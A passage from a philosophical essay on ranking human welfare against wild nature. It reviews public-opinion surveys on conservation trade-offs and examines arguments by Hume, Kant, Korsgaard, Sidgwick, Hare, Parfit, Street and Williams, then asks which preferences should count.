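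The answer also changes when people weigh a species against money rather than a human life. In *The Australian public worries more about losing species than the costs*, Zander, Burton and colleagues used the same method to ask Australians what the government should consider when it invests in conservation. They found that people were more concerned about losing species than about the cost of keeping them. So the same public can, without contradiction, favor species over public money and a person over a species. Surveys that ask how much people would pay for conservation measure something different.

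### Who is asked, and whether there is a middle option

*How scholars prioritize the competing values of conservation and sustainability* reports a survey of 459 conservation scholars, who had to choose between pairs of competing values. Using factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, the researchers identified five priorities. Two of them, "orthodox conservation" and "organism-oriented conservation", lean away from anthropocentrism. The other three, "future generations", "present-day fairness" and "neoliberalism", lean toward it.

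Although the scholars had to choose, most of them showed a strong affinity for several priorities, since a person who picks nature over economic freedom in one question can pick fairness over nature in the next. The researchers concluded that polarized arguments about conservation probably represent few people, and that the details of a case often matter more than a person's favorite priority. "Planet-first" and "humans-first" would therefore be poor descriptions of most of these scholars. The results suggest that many people have no settled ranking of H and P until someone describes the case, although the two still conflict.

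Where people live makes a difference too. WildCRU's *Opinions on conservation are more complex than a Global North vs South* (2025) describes a survey of over 3,300 people in ten populations, from rural and urban parts of sub-Saharan Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Opinions differed more between people living near areas rich in wildlife and people living far away, including in African cities, than between rich and poor countries, which was the division the researchers had expected. People living near wildlife gave more priority to people over wild animals, and to groups of animals over individual animals, while the distant populations leaned the other way on both.

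Of these surveys, this one comes closest to the dispute over Chitwan, and each side can use it. A humans-first person can point out that putting wild animals first is easier for people who will never lose a crop or a relative to an elephant. A planet-first person can reply that the locals have a stake in the outcome, and that people usually want disputes settled by someone with nothing to gain. The local populations also differed among themselves, depending on their economic status, cultural values, experience of conservation policies and trust in institutions.

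The distant populations also differed somewhat from Graber's planet-first view. They favored individual animals over groups, while he cared about species, rivers and wilderness. The locals were closer to him on that question but further from him on how much priority people should get. Neither group's average position matches the ranking the argument depends on, although some individuals in either group may hold it.

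Many people avoid the extremes if a survey lets them. According to GlobeScan's *Public Opinion Is Moving beyond Growth at Any Cost* (2026), a polling consultancy's report on its own research, a middle position is now the most common one in most of the economies it surveyed. Very few people want economic growth even if the environment suffers, and fewer than before want to protect the environment regardless of growth. GlobeScan interprets this as declining support for zero-sum thinking. That may be right, but people who choose a compromise when it is available may still disagree about what to do when it isn't. They have chosen something like M, and the poll doesn't show whether they would prefer H or P.

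### Human extinction, asked five ways

The most extreme attitude, nature without us, requires accepting or even welcoming human extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 143 (78%) said it would. The other 40 chose "not bad", which covers indifference as well as approval. Their reasons may have had nothing to do with nature, so the share who would welcome extinction for the planet's sake is probably well below 22%.

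The researchers then used a thought experiment from the British philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. It is harder to say whether the gap between the first two is larger than the gap between the last two. Someone who thinks the second gap is larger considers extinction *uniquely bad*, since the final 20% of deaths matters more to her than the first 80%. Parfit held this view because only extinction eliminates the whole human future.

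The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. In one version, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people. In another, they left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and in a fourth, they read that this future would be very long and better than today in every way. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

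| Version of the question | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long, very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the differences from the plain question were statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the American sample.

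Some of these shifts reflect more than wording. People told that the future will be wonderful are judging a different outcome from people told nothing, so they have good reason to answer differently. The reminder is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to count preferences, because it mostly told people something they could have worked out for themselves, yet the percentage in the British sample more than doubled. A pollster who used the plain question would report that most people do not find extinction uniquely bad, while one who added the reminder would report an even split.

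The zebra result may help explain the bushfire study. Schubert and colleagues chose zebras because their extinction would have little effect on humans. They think people focus less on immediate suffering when the victims are animals, which makes the loss of the species more noticeable. If so, many people think about animals partly as a species and about humans mainly as individuals. Someone who thinks this way could care a great deal about extinction and still save the man from the fire without hesitation.

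### Oxford's Last Haven and a survey of philosophers

Most of these studies do not separate caring about nature from wanting to leave things as they are. Someone who opposes a dam in a forest may love the forest or may just dislike change. *Last Haven*, a University of Oxford online study that anyone can join, includes dilemmas where protecting nature means preventing a change and others where it means making one. In one, a lucrative farming project threatens the last habitat of tigers. In another, a hospital has to come down to make room for a sanctuary for endangered plants. Because outcome P restores nature, a planet-first person must be willing to consider removing the hospital as well as to resist the farming project.

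*Last Haven* (Awad, 2024), a presentation of the project, described two earlier studies with 441 and 600 participants. The second study used both directions and a sample that represented the United States population by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers varied the species, the building and the number of people the building would serve, up to 50,000. In July 2025, the team posted *Public Views on Conservation-Development Trade-offs* (Awad, Chen and colleagues, 2025) as a preprint, an article not yet peer reviewed. The online game should reach more people than the earlier studies, but its players are self-selected, and Awad listed representation among its challenges.

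Support for preserving a green space can vary widely with the details of the case, even within one sample. The supplement to *Bridging Behavioural Experiments and Participatory Scenario Planning to Address Social Dilemmas*, a companion preprint by Zhu, Awad and colleagues (2025), describes a study in which 360 people read stories about the same urban green space and said whether someone should, or would, support preserving it. Support was 82% when the plants cleaned the air for a person with asthma, and 50% when the person deciding was a developer who had been offered a large profit. In the developer's case, 29% supported the change and 21% supported both options equally. Asking about "should" rather than "would" made little difference. The stories mostly set some human benefits against others, so they reveal little about people who value nature for its own sake.

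Philosophers have not yet provided a useful count of their own views. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction*, a post on a philosophy news site, invited students and professors to answer about 50 questions, but the survey's organizers do not appear to have published the results. One item asked whether a world without humanity would be good, all things considered. A commenter pointed out that this could mean better than nothing or better than a world with people in it, and that someone could believe the first and reject the second. Another commenter objected that many items required predictions nobody could make, such as whether total well-being would rise or fall without humans.

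### What a count can establish

Of the four attitudes, the data best support valuing nature alongside people. The ecocentrists in the American survey thought highly of both, and most of the conservation scholars endorsed several priorities at once. The data also offer some support for putting nature first. A substantial minority attribute more moral worth to nature than to humans, and populations far from wildlife tend to favor wild animals when the animals' interests conflict with people's. None of this shows that a quarter of humanity would choose P over H. Support for nature without humans looks small, and nobody in these studies had to choose human extinction for nature's sake.

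Premise 1 requires only that some people, even if they are few, still disagree once they agree about the facts, and surveys are not well suited to finding them. A respondent who values a forest above a group of strangers may believe that the forest keeps millions of other people alive. If so, she may value nature only for our sake. The bushfire study reduced this problem by stating what would be lost, but respondents could still disagree about how much a snail matters to an ecosystem. Rolston and Graber explained their reasons at length, so they are better evidence for premise 1 than any survey percentage.

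Even a perfect survey would not show which ranking is right. If there is a fact about whether P is better than H, a majority can be wrong about it. If there is no such fact, the survey measures only attitudes, and being in the minority is not a mistake. A humans-first person could still propose that the majority should decide, but she would have to say why that is a good rule and whose answers should count. Polls of villagers near Chitwan and of Londoners could easily produce opposite majorities, and neither poll would show which majority to follow.

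## Attempts to derive the right outcome from reason alone

Mannison wanted to know what the Routleys could tell someone who did not share their feelings about the last man. An argument from reason alone would give them an answer. It would start from commitments that anyone who thinks and chooses already has, and show that some ranking of H, M and P conflicts with those commitments. A person with that ranking would be making a mistake, whatever she felt about forests. Premise 2, which denies that reason privileges any ranking, would then be false.

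Several philosophers have tried to derive values from reason alone. None of them was writing about the planet-first person, but each argument depends heavily on one premise, and we can check whether she has to accept it.

### Hume's scratched finger

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought no such argument could work. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort.

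Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains that Hume took reasoning to be concerned only with beliefs, which are true or false. A desire cannot be false, so on Hume's view it is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief. For example, someone who wants to drain a swamp because she wrongly believes it breeds malaria has an unreasonable desire, but someone who wants to drain it simply because she dislikes swamps does not.

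If Hume is right, the planet-first person's ranking is not contrary to reason, but that does little to recommend it, because the same is true of the ranking of a man who would give up both the tigers and the villagers to save his finger.

Some of Hume's successors place more conditions on desires than he did. On what Parfit calls the Deliberative Theory, an ancestor of the full-information theories of value, people have most reason to do what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Parfit points out that this theory still permits Hume's preference. If a man with a Doomsday Machine met these conditions and still preferred the end of the world to a scratched finger, the theory implies that it would be rational for him to switch the machine on. A defender could reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would want that. But if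 this is true by definition, the defender has already built a judgment about which desires are irrational into the words "thinking clearly". If it is a prediction about human psychology, it might be false.

Parfit concludes that some desires are irrational in themselves. He argues that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, and that a desire is open to criticism if it gives its owner no reason to act. He suggests that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. His example is someone who wants to suffer great pain in the future, though he knows he will hate it and gain nothing from it.

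This standard does not show that the planet-first person is wrong, because even the humans-first person thinks clean rivers and living tigers are worth something. To show that either of them is wrong, we would need a standard for how much things are worth, not just whether they are worth anything.

### Kant's test and Korsgaard's argument

Immanuel Kant thought we could derive a moral standard from reason, without appealing to anyone's desires. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that we should act only on maxims we could will to become universal laws. A maxim is a personal policy, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back".

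To apply the test, we imagine a world where everyone follows the maxim as if by a law of nature. A maxim can fail in two ways. The false promise fails because nobody in that world would believe a promise to repay, so the policy could not work there. Everyone could follow a policy of never helping anyone, but Kant thought that no rational person could will such a world, because she would sometimes need help herself.

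The planet-first person's maxim might be "when wild nature and human welfare conflict, I will protect wild nature". It does not fail as the false promise does, since it works better the more people adopt it. The refusal to help fails on the premise that every rational agent wills whatever help she needs to pursue her own ends. The planet-first person can accept this premise and keep her maxim, even though she could be the one who goes hungry. A wild planet is the end she cares about most, and a rule that left her hungry to preserve one would still serve that end.

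A Kantian could answer that starving people can't protect forests. That would be a good objection if the policy left nobody able to act, but humanity survives in P. The opposite maxim, to protect human welfare whenever it conflicts with wild nature, passes the test just as easily. And since the test applies to policies for acting, both policies could be permissible without either outcome being better.

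Kant had another formula with more content: treat humanity, in yourself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. This gives people a special status, but it needs an argument. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard offered one in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In outline:

1. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. To answer, a person needs some description under which she values herself, such as mother, Nepali or conservationist. Korsgaard calls this a *practical identity*.
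3. She can give up any one of these identities, but she cannot do without all of them, because she is a reflective creature who needs reasons. Being such a creature is what Korsgaard means by "humanity".
4. So if she treats her particular identities as sources of reasons, she must also value the humanity that makes her need them.
5. Reasons are public. If her humanity gives her reasons, it gives other people reasons too, and theirs gives reasons to her.
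6. So anyone who values anything must value humanity in everyone.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which moves from needing something because of one's humanity to valuing that humanity. This is doubtful as a general rule. Illness makes medicine worth having, but a person who values medicine need not value illness. Rolston would object to an earlier step, because he thinks tigers give us reasons whether or not we identify as conservationists. Step 5 is also contested, because the humans-first person can understand why Graber's love of rivers moves him without thinking that it gives her any reason to act.

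Suppose the planet-first person accepts the whole argument anyway. She must now value everyone's capacity to reflect and choose, which is not the same as valuing everyone's welfare. People are better off in H than in P, but it does not follow that their capacity for choice is better respected in H. Korsgaard's conclusion would forbid her to release Graber's virus, since that would treat its victims as mere obstacles. Like Regan's defense of rights, it limits what she may do to bring P about but does not change how she ranks the outcomes. Korsgaard later argued in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that we also have duties to the other animals.

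In *One and the Same Reason*, a doctoral dissertation in the same Kantian tradition, Walden (2011) finds a different weakness in Korsgaard's view. If reflection only means checking one's attitudes against a limited set of higher-order attitudes, people can pass the check in different ways, and different notions of the right and the good will then hold for them. Graber and his opponent could be two such people.

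Walden's remedy is to remove the limit. He holds that reason requires us to test our judgments from more and more perspectives. On his view, if a judgment would not survive in one of them, we have some reason to give it up, though other reasons may outweigh that one. He treats complete agreement as a guiding ideal that nobody could reach, even in principle. He adds that simply being an agent commits a person to negotiating and making laws with other agents.

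The disagreement between the planet-first person and the humans-first person therefore gives each of them some reason to doubt their own ranking. If Walden is right, they have to negotiate, and he has given them no reason to expect the negotiation to end at P, H or M in particular. Tigers and rivers cannot take part, so the planet-first person may also suspect that the procedure favors the other side.

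### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick, who could find nothing that was good independently of consciousness, also looked for moral principles that were self-evident on careful reflection. One is that we have no reason to care less about a moment merely because it comes later. Another is that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than anyone else's. He also thought that a rational being aims at good in general and not merely at some part of it. He concluded that each of us ought to give another person's good as much weight as our own, unless it is smaller, or we are less able to know it or bring it about.

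Sidgwick could not reconcile this with another claim that seemed to him just as reasonable, that a person may give priority to her own happiness. The distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental, so it seems reasonable for her to be especially concerned with her own life. An egoist who claims that his happiness is important from the point of view of the universe is open to the objection that everyone else's is equally important. If he claims only that it is important to *him*, the objection does not apply. Sidgwick called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. He saw that a God who rewarded duty would remove it, but did not think this entitled him to assume that such a God exists. He ended the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) by saying that the search for a perfect ideal of rational conduct was bound to fail.

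A century later, Parfit challenged the egoist's side of the conflict. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man named Proximus who puts off pain even when he knows that the delay will make it much worse. The egoist's best argument for calling this irrational is that pain is no less painful for coming later, but the same is true of pain that someone else feels. If the egoist may care about who feels a pain, Proximus can ask why he may not care about when it is felt.

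The egoist also can't insist that time never matters. Parfit imagines waking in a hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of agonizing surgery yesterday, which he has forgotten, or will have one hour of it later today. He would much prefer to have had the ten hours, and he expects most people to agree. If it's reasonable to care more about future pain than past pain, the egoist needs some other objection to Proximus.

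Parfit has taken away the egoist's best argument, but he allows that the egoist may have others, and that differences between people may matter in a way that differences in timing do not. So he has not proved Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence.

Neither half of the dualism poses much of a problem for the planet-first person. She prefers P even though she would be poorer and sicker there, so she isn't an egoist. She can also accept the axiom of benevolence, because it requires her to weigh the good of individuals impartially without specifying which individuals have a good, or whether anything else matters too. Taylor, who thought that every organism had a good of its own, could have accepted the axiom and applied it to trees.

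Sidgwick needed a further premise to get from the axiom to a ranking of H and P, namely that only desirable consciousness is ultimately good. This premise is not a truth about impartiality, and the planet-first person rejects it. It also doesn't guarantee the humans-first person the ranking she wants. Sidgwick counted animals' pleasures and pains as well as ours, so even on his own theory he could not choose H over P without considering how the animals would fare.

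### Hare and the fanatic

The British philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) once dreamed he was standing on a misty mountaintop, pleased to have found a way of answering moral questions rationally. Then the mist cleared, and he saw the graves of all the other philosophers who had thought the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes the dream from his autobiography and sets out the argument he was pleased with.

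Hare did not believe in moral facts. He started with what people are doing when they say "ought", and thought these judgments have two features. They are *prescriptive*, meaning that anyone who sincerely judges that something ought to happen wants it to happen strongly enough to override her other desires. They are also *universalizable*, meaning that she must make the same judgment about every situation with the same general features, whoever is in it.

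In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare illustrated this with a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B says only "I will put A in prison", we may have no argument against him. If he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a principle that covers his own case, and so to "let C put me in prison". He probably can't bring himself to prescribe that. Even if B had no debts, he would be prescribing prison for himself if he were ever in A's position.

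The argument works only if B does not want to go to prison. Hare saw that it would not persuade someone who cared more about an ideal than about his own interests. He called such a person a *fanatic*, and his best-known example was a Nazi who would want to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. In 1963, Hare accepted that such a man was consistent.

Some planet-first people are fanatics in this sense, and asking them about Chitwan could identify them. Suppose a planet-first person imagines being a villager whose children are hungry because the army keeps her cattle out of the park. If she finds that she would then want the park opened, she cannot consistently say that it ought to stay closed, unless something else outweighs the villager's interest. This is a fair challenge to people who live far from wildlife, who gave wild animals higher priority in WildCRU's survey than people living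 near the animals did. But she may find that she would still want the park closed, in which case Hare's 1963 argument does not show that she is inconsistent.

A tiger presumably cares what happens to it. Someone who would put human beings first even if she were going to be the tiger is as much a fanatic as someone who would keep the park closed even if she were going to be the villager. "Fanatic" is a harsh word, but here it refers to a structural feature that some people who put humans first share.

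Hare closed the loophole in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by adding a premise about the word "I". He now claimed that supposing I am in someone else's position includes giving weight to her preferences about it as if they were mine. Since a moral judgment has to hold whichever position I occupy, I must give equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them. The right principle is therefore the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences overall. On this view, an ideal counts as one more preference, and anyone who lets her own ideal override stronger or more widespread preferences is a kind of egoist.

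*Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, an encyclopedia entry, rather tartly describes this as inventing a conceptual truth to dispose of the fanatic. The premise is plausible for pain, since I may not have fully imagined someone's toothache unless I want it to stop in the case where I have it. It is much less plausible for ideals. I can imagine being a committed Nazi, with all of a Nazi's desires, without wanting the Nazis to win in that case or any other. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, which summarizes a book by Hare's son, Hare admitted that his theory had trouble with ideals, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard argued that the proof fails when extended to them.

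Hare's proof is weakest against ideals, and the planet-first person's ranking is one. She can also reject the charge of egoism, because an egoist makes exceptions for himself, whereas she would accept hunger for the sake of the tigers and would want the same if the ideal were somebody else's. She claims that the river matters, but Hare treats this as the fact that she wants the river to be there. In his theory, a forest also counts only if somebody wants it. He allowed that a person could consider being a mountain or a tree, but he thought this pointless because she could not care what happened to her if she were one.

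Even if she accepted the new premise, she would not have lost. Hare's method favors whichever outcome best satisfies preferences, and in a population of planet-first people that would be P. Under this method, the choice between H and P becomes a question about what people want and which of their wants should count. Hare was unsure whether to include preferences about things outside a person's own experience, and called this unfinished business.

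Hare also accepted that his argument does not apply to anyone who declines to make moral judgments. Graber may have been doing this when he wrote that a river had more value "to me" than a billion people. If he was only reporting what he cared about, he prescribed nothing to anyone, but then he cannot claim that anyone else ought to put the planet first.

Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a more modest version of the argument, which constrains the moral judgments we can make but does not lead to utilitarianism without other arguments. That seems about right for the planet-first person. Hare's argument can make her consider the villager's position seriously, and some people would change their minds if they did.

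### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The arguments from Kant to Hare are all attempts to show that the planet-first person is inconsistent in some way. Parfit thought that a preference could be irrational without any inconsistency, and he invented an example to show this. Parfit (1995), in *An Interview with Derek Parfit*, describes an imaginary man who cares equally about his whole future, except that he does not care at all what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Offered a choice between mild pain on Monday or Wednesday and great agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that it will hurt and that he will be the one who feels it.

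Parfit calls this attitude "quite irrational". The agony will be much worse, which is a reason not to prefer it, and the fact that it will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. If he is right, Hume was wrong, and at least one preference is irrational because of its content.

Sharon Street, an American philosopher and a constructivist, defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Her argument depends on imagining him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, explains that she distinguishes two versions of him. In one, he is indifferent to Tuesday's operation until midnight, when Tuesday arrives and he is horrified by what he has arranged. This version is hardly coherent, because his attitude on Tuesday conflicts with the one he held before.

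In the other version, which Street calls Indy, his attitude stays the same on Tuesdays. He feels the pain but remains calm and detached, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Indy is very strange, but it's hard to say what mistake he is making. Street calls people like him *ideally coherent eccentrics*. She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on their own values, so someone whose values are fully coherent has nothing further to get wrong.

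The blog post objects that Indy isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because on Tuesdays he doesn't suffer. A proper test must make the experiences the same. Suppose he must choose whether a machine gives him intense suffering on Tuesday, while making him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he only seemed reasonable.

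This reply works well against Indy, but less well against Street's general position. She can say that a man who knowingly chooses the machine on Tuesday is even stranger than Indy but still makes no mistake. The post concludes that his choice still seems, intuitively, just as irrational. Most readers will agree, but the disagreement again comes down to intuition, as it did between Mannison and the Routleys.

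Parfit later built a more formal argument on a similar case. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets out its two premises: we have reason now to avoid future agony, and theories that base all reasons on a person's own attitudes cannot explain why. The argument concludes that those theories are false. Sobel accepts the first premise but contests the conclusion, so he has to show how such a theory can explain this reason. Someone can therefore agree with Parfit about agony without agreeing that reasons are independent of what we care about.

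Even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, the planet-first person differs from the man in his example. That man's preference is odd because he treats two pains differently based on a fact that has no bearing on how bad they are. The planet-first person's reasons are that an extinct species is gone for good and that a wild river took a very long time to form. Someone may think these facts matter less than hunger, but unlike the day of the week, they are relevant to the choice.

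The planet-first person can also accuse the humans-first person of drawing an arbitrary distinction, by asking why membership in the species *Homo sapiens* should matter more than a day of the week. The humans-first person will answer that what matters is people's capacity to think, feel and plan, not their species. That is a reasonable answer, but the planet-first person will reply that those capacities are only some of the things worth protecting. Each can explain why her distinctions are relevant. Parfit's example gives us a reason to reject arbitrary distinctions, but it gives us no way to tell which of theirs, if either, is arbitrary.

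### Williams on internal reasons

Even if it were a fact that H is better than P, Graber might still have no reason to act on it. Bernard Williams, whom Hare had taught at Oxford, argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations she already has. He counted loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation among these motivations, as well as cravings. He called reasons that meet this condition *internal* and doubted that there were any others.

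Sound deliberation corrects false beliefs. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. Williams also thought that deliberation has to start from something the person already cares about. His other example comes from Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if nothing Owen cares about would lead him to enlist, he has no reason to, however strongly his family insists that he does.

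Williams argued that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts. If Owen came to believe he had a reason to enlist, that belief might move him. But his family claims he would reach that belief by reasoning correctly, and Williams could not see how reasoning could produce a new motivation without starting from an existing one.

Most planet-first people could reason from what they already care about to some concern for the villagers. They have families, and they know what hunger is. Rolston, who put the tigers first, also sent money to the local hospital. So on Williams's view they have reason to care about people, but they need not be able to reason from there to ranking H above P. If Graber could deliberate forever without reaching that ranking, he has no reason to try to bring about H, and a humans-first person who tells him otherwise is in the same position as Owen's family. Many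 humans-first people may likewise have no reason to bring about P.

In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) opposes this approach. On the theory he prefers, reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, not from our desires. He agrees with Williams about cases like the petrol. A man who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire may act rationally in jumping into the canal, but he has no reason to jump. They disagree about whether someone who has all the facts and still does not care has a reason to act.

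In the interview, Parfit also rejects the link between reasons and motivation, using an example of Korsgaard's. A person too depressed to care about anything can still believe she has a reason to act, because she will later regret not acting. Williams could reply that she has other motivations, which the depression has suppressed. It would be harder to say that about Graber, who is not depressed and expects no regrets.

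Even if Williams is right, premise 2 does not follow. He was writing about what a particular person has reason to do, so H could be the better outcome even though Graber had no reason to promote it. A realist who accepts internal reasons can still say that Graber is wrong about which outcome is better, but she has to admit that he may be wrong without being irrational.

### What reason rules out

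Reason rules out some sets of preferences. Parfit gives the standard example of an inconsistent set: preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Someone with these preferences has made a mistake, but the cycle doesn't show which preference she should drop. Reason also rules out special pleading. Someone who would move Nepali villages to make room for tigers, but would not move her own town for wolves, has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or change her mind about one of them.

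We can also use reason to criticize a ranking that depends on a false belief, as Hume allowed. Suppose a defender of Chitwan would open the park to ploughing if that would end hunger. If she learns that it would, she has to give up her position.

Particular people on either side, and probably many of them, can fail these standards. But the planet-first ranking itself, P ≻ M ≻ H, is compatible with all of them. It is not a cycle, and a person can apply it to her own town as well as everyone else's while knowing exactly what each outcome would contain. The same is true of H ≻ M ≻ P.

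Philosophers still dispute whether reason can do more. Parfit thought that some preferences are irrational in themselves, and many people find his Tuesday case persuasive even though they cannot say what the mistake is. If he was right, one of the two rankings might be irrational in the same way. Nobody has shown that either of them is. This supports premise 2 but does not prove it, since someone may find a better argument. Premise 2 also implies that no *fact* privileges a ranking, and a realist who gives up on deriving values from reason can still hold that such a fact exists.

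The demand for universal principles bears more directly on step 6, the claim that nothing privileges one way of choosing among conflicting preferences. If the planet-first person claims that her ranking ought to prevail because it is hers, she has to accept the same claim from the humans-first person, and they cannot both prevail. So each needs a reason for choosing between the rankings that does not mention her by name. This requirement rules out a few bad procedures but allows many others, including some unattractive ones. For example, "Let whoever controls the army decide" names nobody, and a committed enough believer in strong government might accept it even while imagining herself without an army.

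## Which preferences count, and whether a wish about the planet is one of them

The obvious way to use human preferences in place of an abstract method is to choose the outcome that best satisfies everyone's preferences. This rule names nobody and sounds fairer than leaving the choice to whoever controls the army, but nobody can apply it to H, M and P without first deciding which preferences to count. Hare never settled whether to count wishes about things outside a person's own experience, and the planet-first person's ranking is such a wish.

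### Why philosophers leave some preferences out

Williams imagined a small minority whom the majority dislikes so much that people find it unpleasant just to know the minority is there. If every preference counts, the best policy could be to remove the minority. Chang (2000) follows the debate over cases like this in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. Hare replied that real bigots do not hate strongly enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that large numbers can make up for weak feelings. If removal deprives each victim of 1,000 units of satisfaction and gives each bigot one unit, 1,001 bigots outweigh one victim.

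The same arithmetic applies to Chitwan. If a hundred million people far away mildly like the thought of wild tigers, their combined wishes could outweigh the hunger of several thousand villagers. Although tiger lovers are not bigots, someone who thinks numbers should not decide Williams's case has to explain why they should decide this one.

The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed "input filters", which remove certain kinds of preferences before anyone adds up the rest. He called this laundering preferences. It is hard to choose what to remove without simply imposing the values of whoever designs the filter.

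The economist John Harsanyi proposed one such filter in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, although he also defended what he called preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for her. He replaced mistaken preferences with the ones people would have if they were informed and careful. He then excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if people would still have them after that correction. He reasoned that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill toward everyone, and goodwill toward one person cannot oblige me to help him hurt another.

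Most planet-first people would pass this test. Someone who accepts human hardship for the sake of wild rivers does not want the hardship itself. Graber's hope for a virus is a harder case, because a critic could read it as contempt for people. Two people can both rank P ≻ M ≻ H, one because she loves rivers and the other because he hates people. Harsanyi would have to count her preference and discard his, so he would need to know people's motives as well as their rankings.

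### The stranger on the train

Parfit (1984) gives a reason other than malice for leaving some preferences out. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. If fulfilling any of a person's desires is good for that person, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

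Philosophers call this the case of the stranger on the train. The appendix doesn't mention a train, which Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, traces to an earlier version of the case in the same book. The planet-first person's wish is similar. If a tiger survives in a valley she will never visit, and she never learns of it, it is hard to see how the tiger's survival is good for *her*.

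Parfit considers a narrower view, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. He imagines being an exile who can no longer get news of his children. If one of them dies in an avalanche, this is not bad for him on the Success Theory, even though he wanted the child to live. But suppose he worked hard to prepare his children for life, and their lives go badly because of mistakes he made as a parent. Then his own life has gone worse, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not, even if he never finds out and even if their lives go badly only after he dies.

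On this view, if Chitwan's tigers die out, a warden who spent thirty years protecting them has a worse life because her work failed. The same isn't true of a city dweller who wanted the tigers to survive just as much but did nothing about it. That may be right about whose life went well, but it would be an odd basis for choosing between H and P, because both people rank the outcomes the same way and for the same reasons.

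Heathwood thinks the Success Theory excludes too many desires. When a sports fan's team wins, that seems good for her, even though her desire was about the team. A planet-first person could say the same about hearing that a species has recovered. Heathwood calls this the problem of remote desires and says it still has no generally accepted solution.

Stabell (2019), in *Existence Value, Preference Satisfaction, and the Ethics of Species Extinction*, suggests a different restriction. On his view, a satisfied preference can contribute to a person's well-being if she knows it has been satisfied and it is of good enough quality, for example well informed and not sadistic. This excludes the wish about Parfit's stranger but still lets the sports fan and the tiger lover benefit from good news. A wish about the planet can then be part of human welfare. But Stabell accepts that satisfying such a wish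 may reduce a person's well-being more than it adds to it, as P might for a planet-first person.

### Counting some people twice

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, objected morally to external preferences, which are preferences about which goods and opportunities other people should get. He distinguished them from personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. In his example, a white applicant might favor a law school that excludes black students out of a personal preference, because it improves his own chances, or out of an external one, because he despises black people.

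Suppose five villagers want to farm a valley and four birdwatchers want to keep it as a marsh. If we count only what people want for themselves, the farmers win by five to four. Now add two outsiders who will never visit the valley but side with the birdwatchers because they look down on farmers. The marsh wins by six to five. The farmers have lost because of what other people think of them, which Dworkin called a form of double counting and thought incompatible with treating them as equals.

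The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring the outsiders would be *under*counting, because it would deny them equal weight. Chang points out that counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they should not count. Dworkin later explained that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

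Suppose the two outsiders have no opinion of farmers or birdwatchers and simply want the marsh to exist. They may not have an external preference in Dworkin's sense, since they are not trying to give anything to other people or take anything from them. Their wish expresses no contempt, so his objection about respect loses much of its force. The farmers can still complain that they lost their land to people with nothing at stake in the valley, but that is a different complaint, which would apply even if everybody admired farmers.

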